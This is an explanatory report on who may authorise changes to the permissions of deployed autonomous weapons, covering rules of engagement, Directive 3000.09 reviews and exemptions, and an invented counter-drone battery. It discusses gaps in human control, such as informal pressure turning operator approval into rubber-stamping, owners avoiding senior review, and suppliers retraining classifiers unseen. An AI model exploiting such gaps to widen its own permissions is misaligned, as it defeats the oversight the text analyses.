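# Who may change the operating permissions of deployed autonomous systems

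## What operating permissions are and who sets them

An operating permission is a stated limit on where, when and against what a deployed system may act, and with how much human approval. For example, a missile battery may be permitted to fire only inside a marked zone, or a patrol drone may be required to turn back at a border. Armed forces put these limits partly into orders for people and partly into the machine's controls. They often have to change the limits while the system is in use, such as when the enemy changes its methods or civilians move into the area.

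A widening is a change that lets the system do more, and a tightening is a change that lets it do less. Change control is the procedure for making either kind of change. Somebody requests the change, others assess, approve and test it, and the force then releases it, records it and, if necessary, withdraws it. The main dispute is over who should approve changes. A local authority is the commander or operator in the area of operations who can change a permission there, and who is quick and knows the situation. A central authority (a higher headquarters, a ministry or the political leadership) approves changes from outside the area. It is slower but sees more of the consequences.

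The best-known operating permissions are rules of engagement (ROE), which predate autonomous machines. ROE are directives from a competent authority on when and how forces may use force. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* in the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) explains that they carry policy as well as law. A government may put certain targets off limits, or withhold a particular weapon, to keep a conflict from escalating or because of how an attack would look abroad. Tobias Vestner, a researcher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposed in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that states use ROE for military AI too. ROE could set where operators may use a system, which tasks they may give it, and whether a person controls it directly or only supervises. ROE usually also name who may change which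 parameter at each level of command. Vestner does not document a force that already uses ROE for AI in this way.

### When a weapon counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The directive calls an autonomous weapon system "operator-supervised" if an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must act before the weapon does, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene.

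These terms apply regardless of how the software was made, so a gun that runs on hand-written rules can be fully autonomous. A learned agent is a system that acts by itself and whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. Nobody can tell from its code what it will do in a new situation, so a limit that seems clear in writing may have a different effect in practice.

The same hardware can be a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on its permissions. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission on their own, from recognising a target to attacking it, and Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has found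 a possible target, the operator must decide whether it attacks or aborts. The drone is semi-autonomous under that rule, but if the operator's approval were not required, the same drone with the same software would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. This account relies on Anduril's own description and may not hold for every customer.

The directive's wording leaves some room for argument because it defines an autonomous weapon by what the system *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users *intend* it to do. Just Security's test is whether the weapon is both able and authorised to pick its own targets. That reading seems sensible, but it means nobody can classify a weapon by inspecting it. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is an example. Its maker, STM, says strikes are the job of a human operator, while a 2021 UN report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating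 fighters without a data link to any operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes.

### The layers, from law to software

Six layers of permission affect what a weapon may do at a given moment. Each has its own controlling party and changes at its own speed. The times below are rough, and public documents support only some of them.

| Layer | What it fixes | Who normally holds it | Time to change |
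|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Whom and what anyone may attack, and by what means | States, through treaties and custom; legislatures | Years to decades |
| National policy | Which weapons and uses the country allows itself | Head of government, defence ministry | Months to years |
| ROE | When and how forces may use force in this operation | Political leadership and ministry, then commanders by delegation | Hours to weeks |
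| Mission orders | Tasks, areas, timings, tactics | Commander of the operation or unit | Hours |
| System settings | The values the machine runs on, such as its zone or firing mode | Unit commander or operator | Seconds to minutes |
| Software or trained model | What the machine can recognise and do at all | Developer and programme office, with technical reviewers | Days to months |

Law is the slowest to change. In 2013, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Their experts were still discussing draft text in 2025.

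American policy on autonomy has not changed much faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the first version of Directive 3000.09 to November 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. No updated text seems to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the definitions above are from the 2023 version.

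Rules of engagement (ROE) combine standing rules, which rarely change, with supplementary rules, which can change quickly. The American standing rules date from June 2005 and were still current when the Army issued its 2020 handbook. The Secretary of Defense and commanders issue supplementary rules for a region or a mission, and these can be "quite fluid" in the first days of an operation. Generally, only the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of a whole region or function) can issue measures that permit something extra. Lower commanders can only add restrictions, and they must report upward when they tighten rules that the Secretary approved.

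The handbook advises staffs to put tactics, control lines and weapon-safety steps in ordinary orders or unit procedures rather than in the ROE, because writing tactics into the ROE reduces flexibility. They are also easier to change there. A commander can redraw a control line in an afternoon, but changing one written into the ROE may require approval from several levels up.

An operator can change a setting in seconds, provided the layers above allow the new value. Changes below the settings take longer, because new software or a retrained model has to pass technical reviews. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 aims to cut the approval time for tested counter-drone systems from months to days or weeks, according to the department's release, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend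 American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. If an approving office has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* also reports, so a base may get a new weapon sooner without gaining any more freedom to fire it.

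The software layer is also the one that a private company may be able to change. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026 requires a human to review and approve any change to safety-critical functions in code written by AI tools. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

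Rules of engagement (ROE) may permit less than the law does, but never more. American commanders must write rules that comply with the law of armed conflict, other applicable law and the rules of the commanders above them. Orders and system settings are limited in the same way by the layers above them, so a system may do only what every layer allows. Anyone who controls one layer can therefore restrict what the system may do. Expanding its permissions requires changing every layer that forbids the expansion, which takes at least as long as the slowest of those changes.

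Nesting determines who has authority, but a new rule from headquarters doesn't change what a weapon does until somebody enters it. Armies have a similar problem with the pocket cards that summarise soldiers' ROE, which can go out of date. The handbook suggests printing each new version on card of a different colour and destroying the old ones, or dating every card.

Under the American standing rules, limits on force for accomplishing a mission do not affect a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force. Commanders at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent, but they should use no more force than a decisive response requires. If an automated weapon's software blocks every shot beyond a certain distance, a commander may be entitled to fire at a more distant attacker but unable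 to do so with that weapon. According to the handbook, the line between defending a unit and pursuing a mission is not always clear, which makes it easy to label an unapproved widening of permissions as self-defence.

### A running example

The following case is invented, but its setting is real. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases. It also describes a revised memorandum, dated 5 November, in which Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Commanders in this field are under pressure to widen operating permissions.

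Suppose that an American base abroad, where the standing ROE apply, has a counter-drone battery. It consists of sensors, a gun and a learned classifier: software that has learned from labelled examples to tell a small drone from a bird or an airliner. The battery has four permissions. It may fire only within 3 km of the base, and only at small uncrewed aircraft; an operator must approve each shot; and there is a cap on shots per hour. After several raids the base's staff propose four changes:

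- A: extend the zone from 3 km to 5 km.
- B: add a new class of drone to the permitted targets.
- C: let the battery fire automatically while an operator supervises and can stop it.
- D: allow attacks on the people who launch the drones.

Proposal A changes one setting, but if the zone is a circle, its area grows from about 28 to about 79 square kilometres, and the added ring may contain roads, houses and other people's aircraft. If reviewers had already examined every distance up to 5 km, the change would fall within an approved range, a set of values that people may use without a new review, and the local commander could make it at once. A higher commander might also have granted pre-delegation, which is authority given in advance to a lower level for use under stated conditions, such as a raid by more than ten drones.

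B depends on the trained model. A new rule can name the new drone in one sentence, but the classifier may never have been trained on one. Only tests will show whether it recognises the drone and what else it now mistakes for one.

The battery is semi-autonomous while an operator approves each shot. Under C it would become an operator-supervised autonomous weapon with no change to its hardware, as an Altius would. It would also become a learned agent in the full sense, because the classifier's label would lead directly to a shot. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a similar expected move on a larger scale, from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop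 for critical decisions. The battery's hourly cap mainly saves ammunition while an operator approves every shot, but under automatic fire it would limit how many wrong shots the gun can take before someone intervenes.

D begins at the top layer because it moves from objects to people. Members of a force that the United States has declared hostile are still protected once they surrender or wounds or sickness put them out of the fight, and a classifier trained on aircraft has no category for either condition.

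Any of these limits can be enforced or instructed. With an enforced permission, a separate mechanism blocks a prohibited action whatever the agent decides, such as a counter that cuts the firing circuit at the hourly cap. An instructed permission is a limit that people tell the agent to respect, but the agent may misread or ignore it. "Small uncrewed aircraft only" is hard to enforce completely, because a gate that blocks every shot at anything the classifier labels otherwise will still allow a shot at an air ambulance that the classifier mistakes for a drone.

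People can also change what the battery does without changing its permissions. An informal direction is a spoken, implied or tolerated instruction that alters what people or systems do without going through change control. For example, a commander might tell the crew after a bad night that nothing is to get through again. The commander has not proposed a change to the permissions, but if the operator then approves every shot without looking, the base has something close to C.

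## How rules of engagement are changed during an operation

Staff who want automatic fire openly approved, rather than gradually adopted without approval, must send a request up the chain of command. NATO and the United States use similar procedures. When a commander finds that the rules do not fit the task, the staff draft a change, lawyers review it, a higher authority decides, and the decision is issued in orders to the people who will act on it.

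The governing texts are only partly public. *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) cites NATO's basic paper on rules of engagement, issued by its Military Committee, as MC 362/2, while the previous edition, *AJP-3*, cites MC 362/1. The American standing rules are an instruction of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CJCSI 3121.01B, and several of its annexes are secret.

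### The need and the draft

In both the NATO and American systems, commanders at any level may ask for a change to the rules of engagement. NATO expects the commander of a joint task force to keep reviewing whether the rules are adequate. An American commander may ask for a change when the rules are unclear, too restrictive or otherwise unsuitable for the mission.

Sometimes no change is necessary. The American standing rules are permissive by design, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless a superior has restricted it or it is listed as needing prior approval. Lawyers at higher headquarters therefore sometimes tell a unit requesting a change that it already has the authority it wants. If the base commander set the counter-drone battery's 3 km limit on his own authority, he can presumably lift it, but if his superior set it, he has to ask that superior.

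The operations staff lead the drafting, with help from a military lawyer and people from the other sections. The Americans call this group an ROE planning cell. Drafters seldom write a rule from scratch. American drafters choose from numbered "supplemental measures", which are ready-made options for adding a permission or restriction to the standing rules. The instruction lists these measures separately for general, maritime, air, land and space operations.

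NATO and the European Union have similar collections of sample rules, as does the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law publishes for any country to use. Many of the samples have blanks where the drafter fills in the place, target or weapon. The NATO and EU texts mark a blank with "DESIG" and the Sanremo text with "SPECIFY", according to *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), a chapter that Boddens Hosang, a senior legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, wrote in a personal capacity. A change during an operation may therefore consist of a rule's number and one newly filled blank.

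When American planners compare courses of action, they also consider what would happen to each one if the authorities did not approve the rules it needs. At the base, the planners would have to work out whether the battery could still cope with a large raid if an operator had to approve every shot.

### Advice and the request

The lawyers check the draft against national law and policy, international law, the host country's law and agreements, any Security Council resolution behind the mission, and the rules of allied forces. Host-country agreements can be difficult to apply. For example, extending the firing zone to 5 km could breach an agreement about the airspace around the base. The American standing rules forbid interpreting such an agreement as limiting the forces' right of self-defence, but the host government may interpret the agreement differently.

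After an internal review, the staff sends the request up the chain of command in a separate message with a set format. American staffs normally do not put it in the operation order. The request must include a justification, and *Rules of Engagement* warns drafters that the senior headquarters have already considered the baseline rules carefully. The best argument is usually a circumstance that the original planners could not have foreseen, such as a new kind of drone. Requests for measures that only the President or the Secretary of Defense can approve should be relatively rare.

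Any headquarters that the request passes through may refuse it. This keeps weak requests from reaching the final authority, but it also means that five bases could ask for the same change and the Secretary might not hear of any of them. The military lawyers' handbook recommends staying in close touch with lawyers at the higher levels, partly to keep borderline requests from being refused and partly to avoid submitting requests that have no chance of approval.

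### The decision and the implementing order

NATO uses three messages to change rules of engagement (ROE). A commander sends an ROE request (ROEREQ) up the chain of command, an ROE authorisation (ROEAUTH) carries the decision down, and an ROE implementation message (ROEIMPL) puts the rules into force for subordinate units. The North Atlantic Council, on which every member state sits, authorises the ROE when it approves the operational plan, and it alone authorises later changes. Because the Council works by consensus, one government can block a change.

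In the American system, the Secretary's decision goes to the combatant commander, who adds measures from the group that he controls and passes the result to the task force commander, who may add more. *Rules of Engagement* gives the example of artillery fire at a target that no observer can see. If the combatant commander's message does not restrict such fire, the task force commander can add a restriction before sending the troops a single message with parts written at all three levels.

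Because authorisation and implementation are separate, a NATO commander can hold back a rule that the Council has approved and release it later. For example, the Council might authorise attacks on a certain class of boat, while the commander keeps that rule in reserve until the boats start laying mines. The governments then complete the slow process of reaching agreement before the crisis begins. Unlike pre-delegation, which lets the lower commander decide whether the agreed conditions have arisen, a reserve rule leaves that decision to the higher commander, who must therefore be reachable. A reserve rule can also cause confusion, because a unit that learns of the authorisation may assume that it can already act on it.

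### Cards, training and confirmation

Soldiers rarely see the full ROE. They carry pocket cards, which should be unclassified and written in short sentences with one idea in each. Boddens Hosang notes an exception for combat pilots, who normally carry a summary of the actual ROE in their special instructions. If an operation has several phases and the rules for each are known beforehand, *Rules of Engagement* recommends putting them all on one card. Coalition forces may also need translated cards.

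Soldiers can't consult a card during a firefight, so training matters more than the card. They first discuss terms such as "hostile intent" with their sergeants. The squad then does an exercise in which role players approach a checkpoint, for example, at first peacefully, then shouting or spitting, and perhaps finally shooting. Soldiers practise recognising when the threat justifies more force. The commander is responsible for this training, and staffs have their own exercises. A one-line change to the ROE takes effect at once, but troops may therefore need days of practice before they apply it reliably.

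The last step is to confirm that every unit is using the new rules. American commanders and their staffs must ensure that only the latest numbered ROE message is in use throughout the force, keep a catalogue of all requests and approvals, and monitor the training. Lawyers should periodically check the message traffic for changes they have missed. The unclassified annex on the ROE process does not prescribe a receipt or spot check to show headquarters that every unit has changed over. Part of this is easier with a machine, because someone can read back the value stored in it.

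### What a subordinate may change alone

Officers often summarise the doctrine by saying that lower levels may tighten the rules but not widen them. The American text supports this only with qualifications:

| Change under the American standing rules | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Restrict rules that the Secretary approved | A commander at any level, unless a superior has withheld that power |
| Limit individual self-defence by members of a unit | The unit commander |
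| Limit a unit's right to defend itself | Nobody, by means of supplemental measures |
| Permit a weapon or tactic on the combatant commanders' list | The combatant commander |
| Permit a weapon or tactic on the Secretary's list | The Secretary or the President |
| Authorise the defence of foreign forces or civilians | The Secretary or the President |

Although combatant commanders are subordinates, they can widen the rules within their own lists. A superior may forbid lower commanders to tighten the rules.

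Commanders at every level must report any tightening of the rules. The notice goes to the Secretary through the Chairman as soon as practicable or, when time is critical, to both at once. Combatant commanders must also report every supplemental measure they issue on their own authority. The instruction gives no reason for these duties, but an obvious one is that a restriction that looks harmless to the officer who adds it may leave a neighbouring unit without the fire support it was counting on. Small margins of caution added at several levels may also combine to prevent the troops from doing what the Secretary intended.

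Whether a change widens permissions depends on the default. The standing ROE permit any lawful weapon or tactic that no one has restricted. The separate standing rules for the use of force, which cover security duties at bases in the United States, require the Secretary's approval for any specific weapon or tactic they do not already approve. A commander abroad could therefore use a new kind of weapon without a request, while a commander at home would have to ask. A designer who adopts the rule "tighten but not widen" also needs to choose a default.

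Even the American instruction is inconsistent about who may approve which measures. Its main text assigns measures 001 to 099 to the Secretary and lets commanders use 100 to 599 to set limits. One annex, however, requires approval by the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander for measures 001 to 199, and another opens 200 to 699 to other commanders. A staff officer who relied on the main text could issue measure 150 without the authority to do so.

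### National caveats

In a coalition, each contingent remains subject to its own country's law. Governments therefore attach national caveats, which restrict what their forces may do under the common ROE, and sometimes add instructions on how to apply a rule. NATO requires contingents to tell its commanders about these early, because caveats affect which troops a commander can send. Some member states do not allow deadly force to protect property, so their soldiers may be a poor choice for guarding a depot.

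If the Council widens the rules of engagement, the change may therefore have no effect on some contingents. For example, if the Council permitted automatic fire against drones but one country did not, that country's batteries would still need an operator's approval for each shot, while others under the same commander and rules could fire automatically. A government can also add a caveat partway through an operation, when political support at home weakens.

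American forces under a multinational commander follow the multinational ROE for their mission only if the Secretary has ordered it. If those rules seem to conflict with the American right of self-defence, the forces refer the question up the American chain of command and stay under American ROE until it is resolved.

### Weapons control status

Air defence has a permission with preset values, which commanders can change in seconds by radio. It is called the weapons control status:

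- Weapons hold: crews fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- Weapons tight: crews fire only at aircraft that they have positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: crews may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly.

Changing the status from "tight" to "free" allows crews to fire on aircraft they cannot identify. A commander can set different statuses for aeroplanes, helicopters, missiles and drones, or for different areas and times. Setting "free" for drones therefore need not endanger an airliner, provided that the crew can tell a drone from an airliner.

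In American doctrine, the area air defence commander, who is responsible for air defence across a theatre, sets the status and may delegate that power to regional commanders. A ground commander may impose a stricter status on the units under his control, but not a looser one. For example, he can order his batteries to hold fire while friendly helicopters pass, but he needs approval to declare them free again if the theatre's status is "tight". This limit makes sense because a ground commander often cannot see which friendly aircraft are about to cross his area. Holding fire also carries a risk, since a bomber that one battery lets through may hit somebody else.

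The weapons control status comes close to an approved range, because everybody learns its three values beforehand and nobody has to draft anything during a raid. The status governs the crew's decision to fire but does not set the gun's firing mode. A battery under "weapons tight" might therefore wait for an operator or fire automatically, in which case its software has to apply some definition of "positively identified".

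### Three formal changes

Governments seldom publish changes to their ROE. In three recent cases, however, enough has come out to show who gained authority.

According to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, Israel's military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas's attack was still under way. It allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes on thousands of militants and sites that had not been a priority in earlier wars, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the newspaper reported, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and the limit had rarely risen to ten or more.

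The order set a limit for each strike but not for the total. On 8 October the leadership capped the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger at 500 a day. Officers told the newspaper that the cap was a precaution to restrain the number of strikes, while a legal scholar warned that officers might mistake it for a quota. The leadership removed the cap two days later. In November it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

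In its reply, the Israeli military acknowledged that its ROE had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It called the conflict unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians, and Hamas's tunnels. The newspaper counted nearly 30,000 munitions fired into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined. The order probably contributed a great deal to that, since it widened the range of targets and let more officers approve them. But Israel's war aims changed on the same day, and the count does not show how much of the firing resulted from the new rules and how much from the decision to fight a much larger war.

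CBS News reported on 28 February 2025 that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive relaxing the limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional war zones. He signed it during a meeting in Germany with leaders of US Africa Command. Under the Biden administration's policy, such operations had generally needed White House approval. The directive let combatant commanders approve more of them themselves and widened the range of people they could target. American strikes in Somalia rose from about ten in 2024 to more than a hundred in 2025, according to counts by the think tank New America. The delegation made that pace easier, but it cannot be the whole cause, because Trump himself ordered the year's first strikes on 1 February, before the change became known, and fighting on the ground in Somalia had also intensified.

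John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, told Parliament on 22 January 2025 that he had changed the Royal Navy's ROE so that warships could get closer to the *Yantar*, a Russian vessel that Britain regards as a spy ship, and track her better. The change did not concern opening fire. NATO says ROE also regulate behaviour that another country might find provocative, which can include sailing close to a foreign ship. Captains could now sail closer but could not change the limit themselves, and the government did not publish the old or new distances. In November 2025, Healey reported that the *Yantar* was back near British waters and had pointed lasers at the pilots of a British patrol aircraft. Closer tracking evidently did not keep her away, though it may have helped the Navy learn more about her.

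### Governing military AI through ROE

Vestner's proposal to use rules of engagement (ROE) for military AI relies on these procedures for changing them. In his article for the Lieber Institute, he argues that rules for military AI must be concrete enough to guide behaviour in a particular mission and flexible enough to change as the mission does. He uses the term "cascading letter of authority" for the part of the ROE that sets out who may change what.

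For the counter-drone battery, such a letter might reserve automatic fire for the combatant commander, let the base commander move the firing zone anywhere up to 5 km, and let the shift leader only shorten it. This division is only an illustration, because Vestner gives no sample letter. His ROE would also state when a system must flag an unexpected event, when the operator must tell a superior, and when a commander must get legal advice. They could specify whether an algorithm needs another legal review after it develops new features.

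Vestner's earlier paper, *From Strategy to Orders* (2023), suggested that ROE could be a framework "to be programmed into the AI system". The rules would define a zone or a list of tasks within which the *system* may act. In his 2024 article, the same example has become a zone or a list of tasks for which *operators* may use the system. The 2024 version is easier to defend because a person would follow the rules when deciding whether to switch a machine on, while the 2023 version would require somebody to turn the rules into software.

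Vestner also expected that AI systems would probably not need orders, since developers' parameters and operators' inputs would take their place. He wrote that tests had shown machines are not inherently at risk of disobeying commands, but his source is a 2015 news article about teaching robots how to reject orders, which is weak support for a claim about learned agents. He warned that AI might produce more nuanced rules of engagement that change more rapidly, and that staff might then struggle to keep track of who, or what, may use force.

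The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, planned a workshop for 6 and 7 November 2024 at which fifteen soldiers, technical specialists and researchers would draft rules of engagement for an AI system in a hypothetical case (*Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence*, 2024). The organisers reasoned that many operators would not understand a technical description of the system, so a short instruction might serve them better (*DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI*, 2024). For example, a headquarters could forbid the system's use in conditions where nobody had tested it, or where tired operators would be likely to accept whatever it suggested.

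A fictional exercise with experts led to a 32-page policy brief, *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025). The experts agreed that rules of engagement remain fundamental, but they thought AI's complexity and unpredictability might call for separate directives for particular systems and contexts. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025) adds that such directives need thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continued training for operators. These conclusions are informed opinion, and the institute reports no field trials of the resulting rules.

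### From a rule to a machine setting

Rules of engagement (ROE) are written for people to interpret. Under the American standing rules, whether an attack is imminent depends on "all facts and circumstances known to U.S. forces at the time", and ROE can never replace a commander's sound judgement. Soldiers learn to make such judgements by training with role players at a checkpoint. For a machine, a rule must be converted into a value it can execute, which is far easier for some rules than for others.

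Even a distance limit such as "5 km", which could go straight into a blank in a sample rule, needs interpretation. An engineer must decide whether to measure from the centre of the base or from its fence, and whether the drone must be inside the zone when the gun fires or when the shell arrives. If a drone flies away at 40 metres per second and the shell needs five seconds to reach it, the drone travels 200 metres between those two moments. A human gunner would use common sense near the boundary, but the software will apply whichever reading the engineer chose.

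Identification is harder. An operator who reads "positively identified as hostile" knows to look again if in doubt. The classifier produces a score, and somebody must decide how high it has to be before the gun may fire. Suppose 2,000 birds and harmless aircraft cross the zone each week. If the minimum score lets through one error in a thousand, automatic fire would produce about two wrong shots a week, and if it lets through one in a hundred, about twenty. The ROE message would be the same in both cases. Whoever sets the minimum score therefore controls a large part of the permission, and in the procedures described above, that person may be a technician who never sees an ROE request.

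Software may have no measurement that identifies hostile intent. It can measure a drone's speed, height and heading, but a lost hobby drone and an attacking one can match on all three. A machine can follow an order to treat every drone on a certain course as hostile, but that rule is broader than the one the force gave its soldiers.

Forces could write the machine's values into the ROE. Boddens Hosang thinks the classic system can cope with autonomous weapons for now, but that forces may eventually have to move from rules for operators to rules for specific weapons. This conflicts with the handbook's advice to keep tactics and weapon-safety steps out of ROE. With a cascading letter of authority, the ROE could instead name the level that may set each value and leave the value itself in a lower order, where it is easier to change.

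Specifying who may change a parameter does not fix the parameter's effect. Vestner considers adjustable parameters especially useful for systems that learn from new inputs. But if a supplier retrains the classifier, the same threshold score may accept more birds or fewer drones as targets than before, even though no commander has changed a rule and nobody has sent an ROE message.

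## Which changes to the system need a fresh review, and what suppliers may change

Because retraining can change what a gun fires at without any change to the rules, a force has to decide which changes to the machine must go back to its reviewers. Most proposed changes belong in one of three groups:

- A setting inside the approved range. Reviewers have already examined the new value, so an authorised person may enter it at once.
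- A change that needs new testing. The system keeps its purpose, but the old tests do not show how it will behave afterwards.
- A change that makes it in effect a different system. It will do a job, or take a kind of decision, that nobody has approved, so senior officials must decide again whether the force should have it.

The number of lines edited is a poor guide to whether a change needs a fresh review. Switching the counter-drone battery from operator approval to automatic fire may take one line in a configuration file, while a new ammunition display might take thousands of lines of code and need only a routine test. Whether a change needs a fresh review depends on what the reviewers examined and approved, so a force that kept no record of this cannot tell which changes need one.

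### When the Pentagon requires a new senior review

Most of the rules on changes in Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, fit these three labels, though the directive does not use them. Unless an exemption applies, the Department of Defense requires two senior reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before fielding (making it available for operations). Three officials must approve the weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

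A modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if it "substantially" differs from the original in any of five matters:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which the force intends to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the force expects from an adversary

The directive does not define "substantially" numerically, so it is unclear whether a classifier whose error rate has doubled, or a firing zone that has grown by half, would qualify. The difference must also take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, so the decision depends heavily on how widely officials drew that scope. Hardly any later change would fall outside an approval to use a gun against "aerial threats near military bases", but most changes would be easy to judge if the approval specified drones under 25 kg within 5 km of a base.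 A force that wants predictable decisions should put such figures in the approval.

Under the directive, the baseline for judging a modified weapon is the version that officials approved, which may not be the previous version. Ten updates may each be trivial but together produce a weapon that differs substantially from the approved one. A programme office that compares each version only with its predecessor will miss the cumulative change.

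The military service or agency that owns the weapon submits it for review. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the owner asks. The directive does not assign any independent body to check a decision not to submit, so an owner in a hurry has a reason to find that a difference is not substantial.

The rule covers *modified* versions, so it is also unclear whether an unmodified gun needs a new review when it moves from a desert to a city. Another provision requires the owner to watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. That provision should cover the move, but it would lead to more testing rather than a review by the senior officials.

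### Weapons exempt from senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
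- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

A saturation attack sends so many weapons at once that defenders cannot deal with them one by one. The directive does not define "time-critical". Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying equipment. Pentagon acquisition guidance must also require someone to document, before development and again before fielding, why the exemption applies.

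The five matters are of little use for an exempt weapon, because applying them means comparing a change with an earlier senior approval, and an exempt weapon has none. Its owner has to ask instead whether the changed weapon still fits the exemption. For most counter-drone guns, the answer determines who may approve a change.

Paragraph 2.12.c of the directive also requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody employs or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific senior approval. The word "employs" matters because a crew can take a weapon outside its exemption just by aiming it at something else. Combatant commanders must also use each weapon consistently with its testing, its operators' training and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A commander therefore may not turn on an automatic mode of the battery that nobody approved.

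### New testing and the urgent-need waiver

Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, Section 3 of the directive requires appropriate testing of any further change to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new "operating states", the conditions a system can be in. The counter-drone battery might have four: standby, tracking, waiting for approval, and firing. The director of operational test and evaluation, the Pentagon's senior official for realistic weapons tests, can order tailored tests of each new or revised state.

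The director can also order new operational tests of the whole system if the "state transition matrix" changes. This matrix records which states can lead to which others. Today the battery can reach "firing" only from "waiting for approval". Automatic fire would add a direct path from "tracking" to "firing", which could create problems that testing the gun or the classifier alone would not reveal. For instance, the battery might return to automatic mode after a power cut while the crew believe it is back under manual control.

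A list of states is less informative about a learned agent, because retraining can change which objects make the battery switch from one state to another without changing the four states or the paths between them. Retraining is still a software change, so Section 3 applies, but the testers have to examine how the classifier behaves as well as the diagram.

Paragraph 4.2 lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review afterwards. However, the waiver covers only paragraph 1.2.c and Section 4, which contain the senior review and its criteria. The testing rules in Section 3 and the separate duty to carry out legal reviews still apply.

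The missing expiry date is a weakness. NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence AI, sets stricter terms for a different kind of exception. If an agency needs to keep working with a supplier whose contracts it would otherwise have to end, it may grant an exception for at most one year and must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The Pentagon could put similar terms into its waivers for weapons.

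### Sorting the four proposals

The staff at the base abroad proposed extending the battery's zone from 3 km to 5 km (A), adding a new class of drone (B), allowing automatic fire under supervision (C) and attacking the people who launch the drones (D). The battery currently needs an operator's approval for every shot.

A is a setting inside the approved range if the reviewers examined distances up to 5 km. Otherwise it needs new testing. In a camera image, a drone at 5 km is three-fifths as wide and high as at 3 km, so it fills only 36% of the area. A classifier that could tell a drone from a gull at 3 km may fail with about a third of the detail. The gun's accuracy and where its stray rounds land also need checking.

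B needs new testing even if the classifier already has a label for the new drone, because testers have to check how well it applies that label. If the supplier must retrain the classifier, testers should also repeat the old tests, since the new version may classify the old drones differently. B does not require senior review while the battery remains semi-autonomous.

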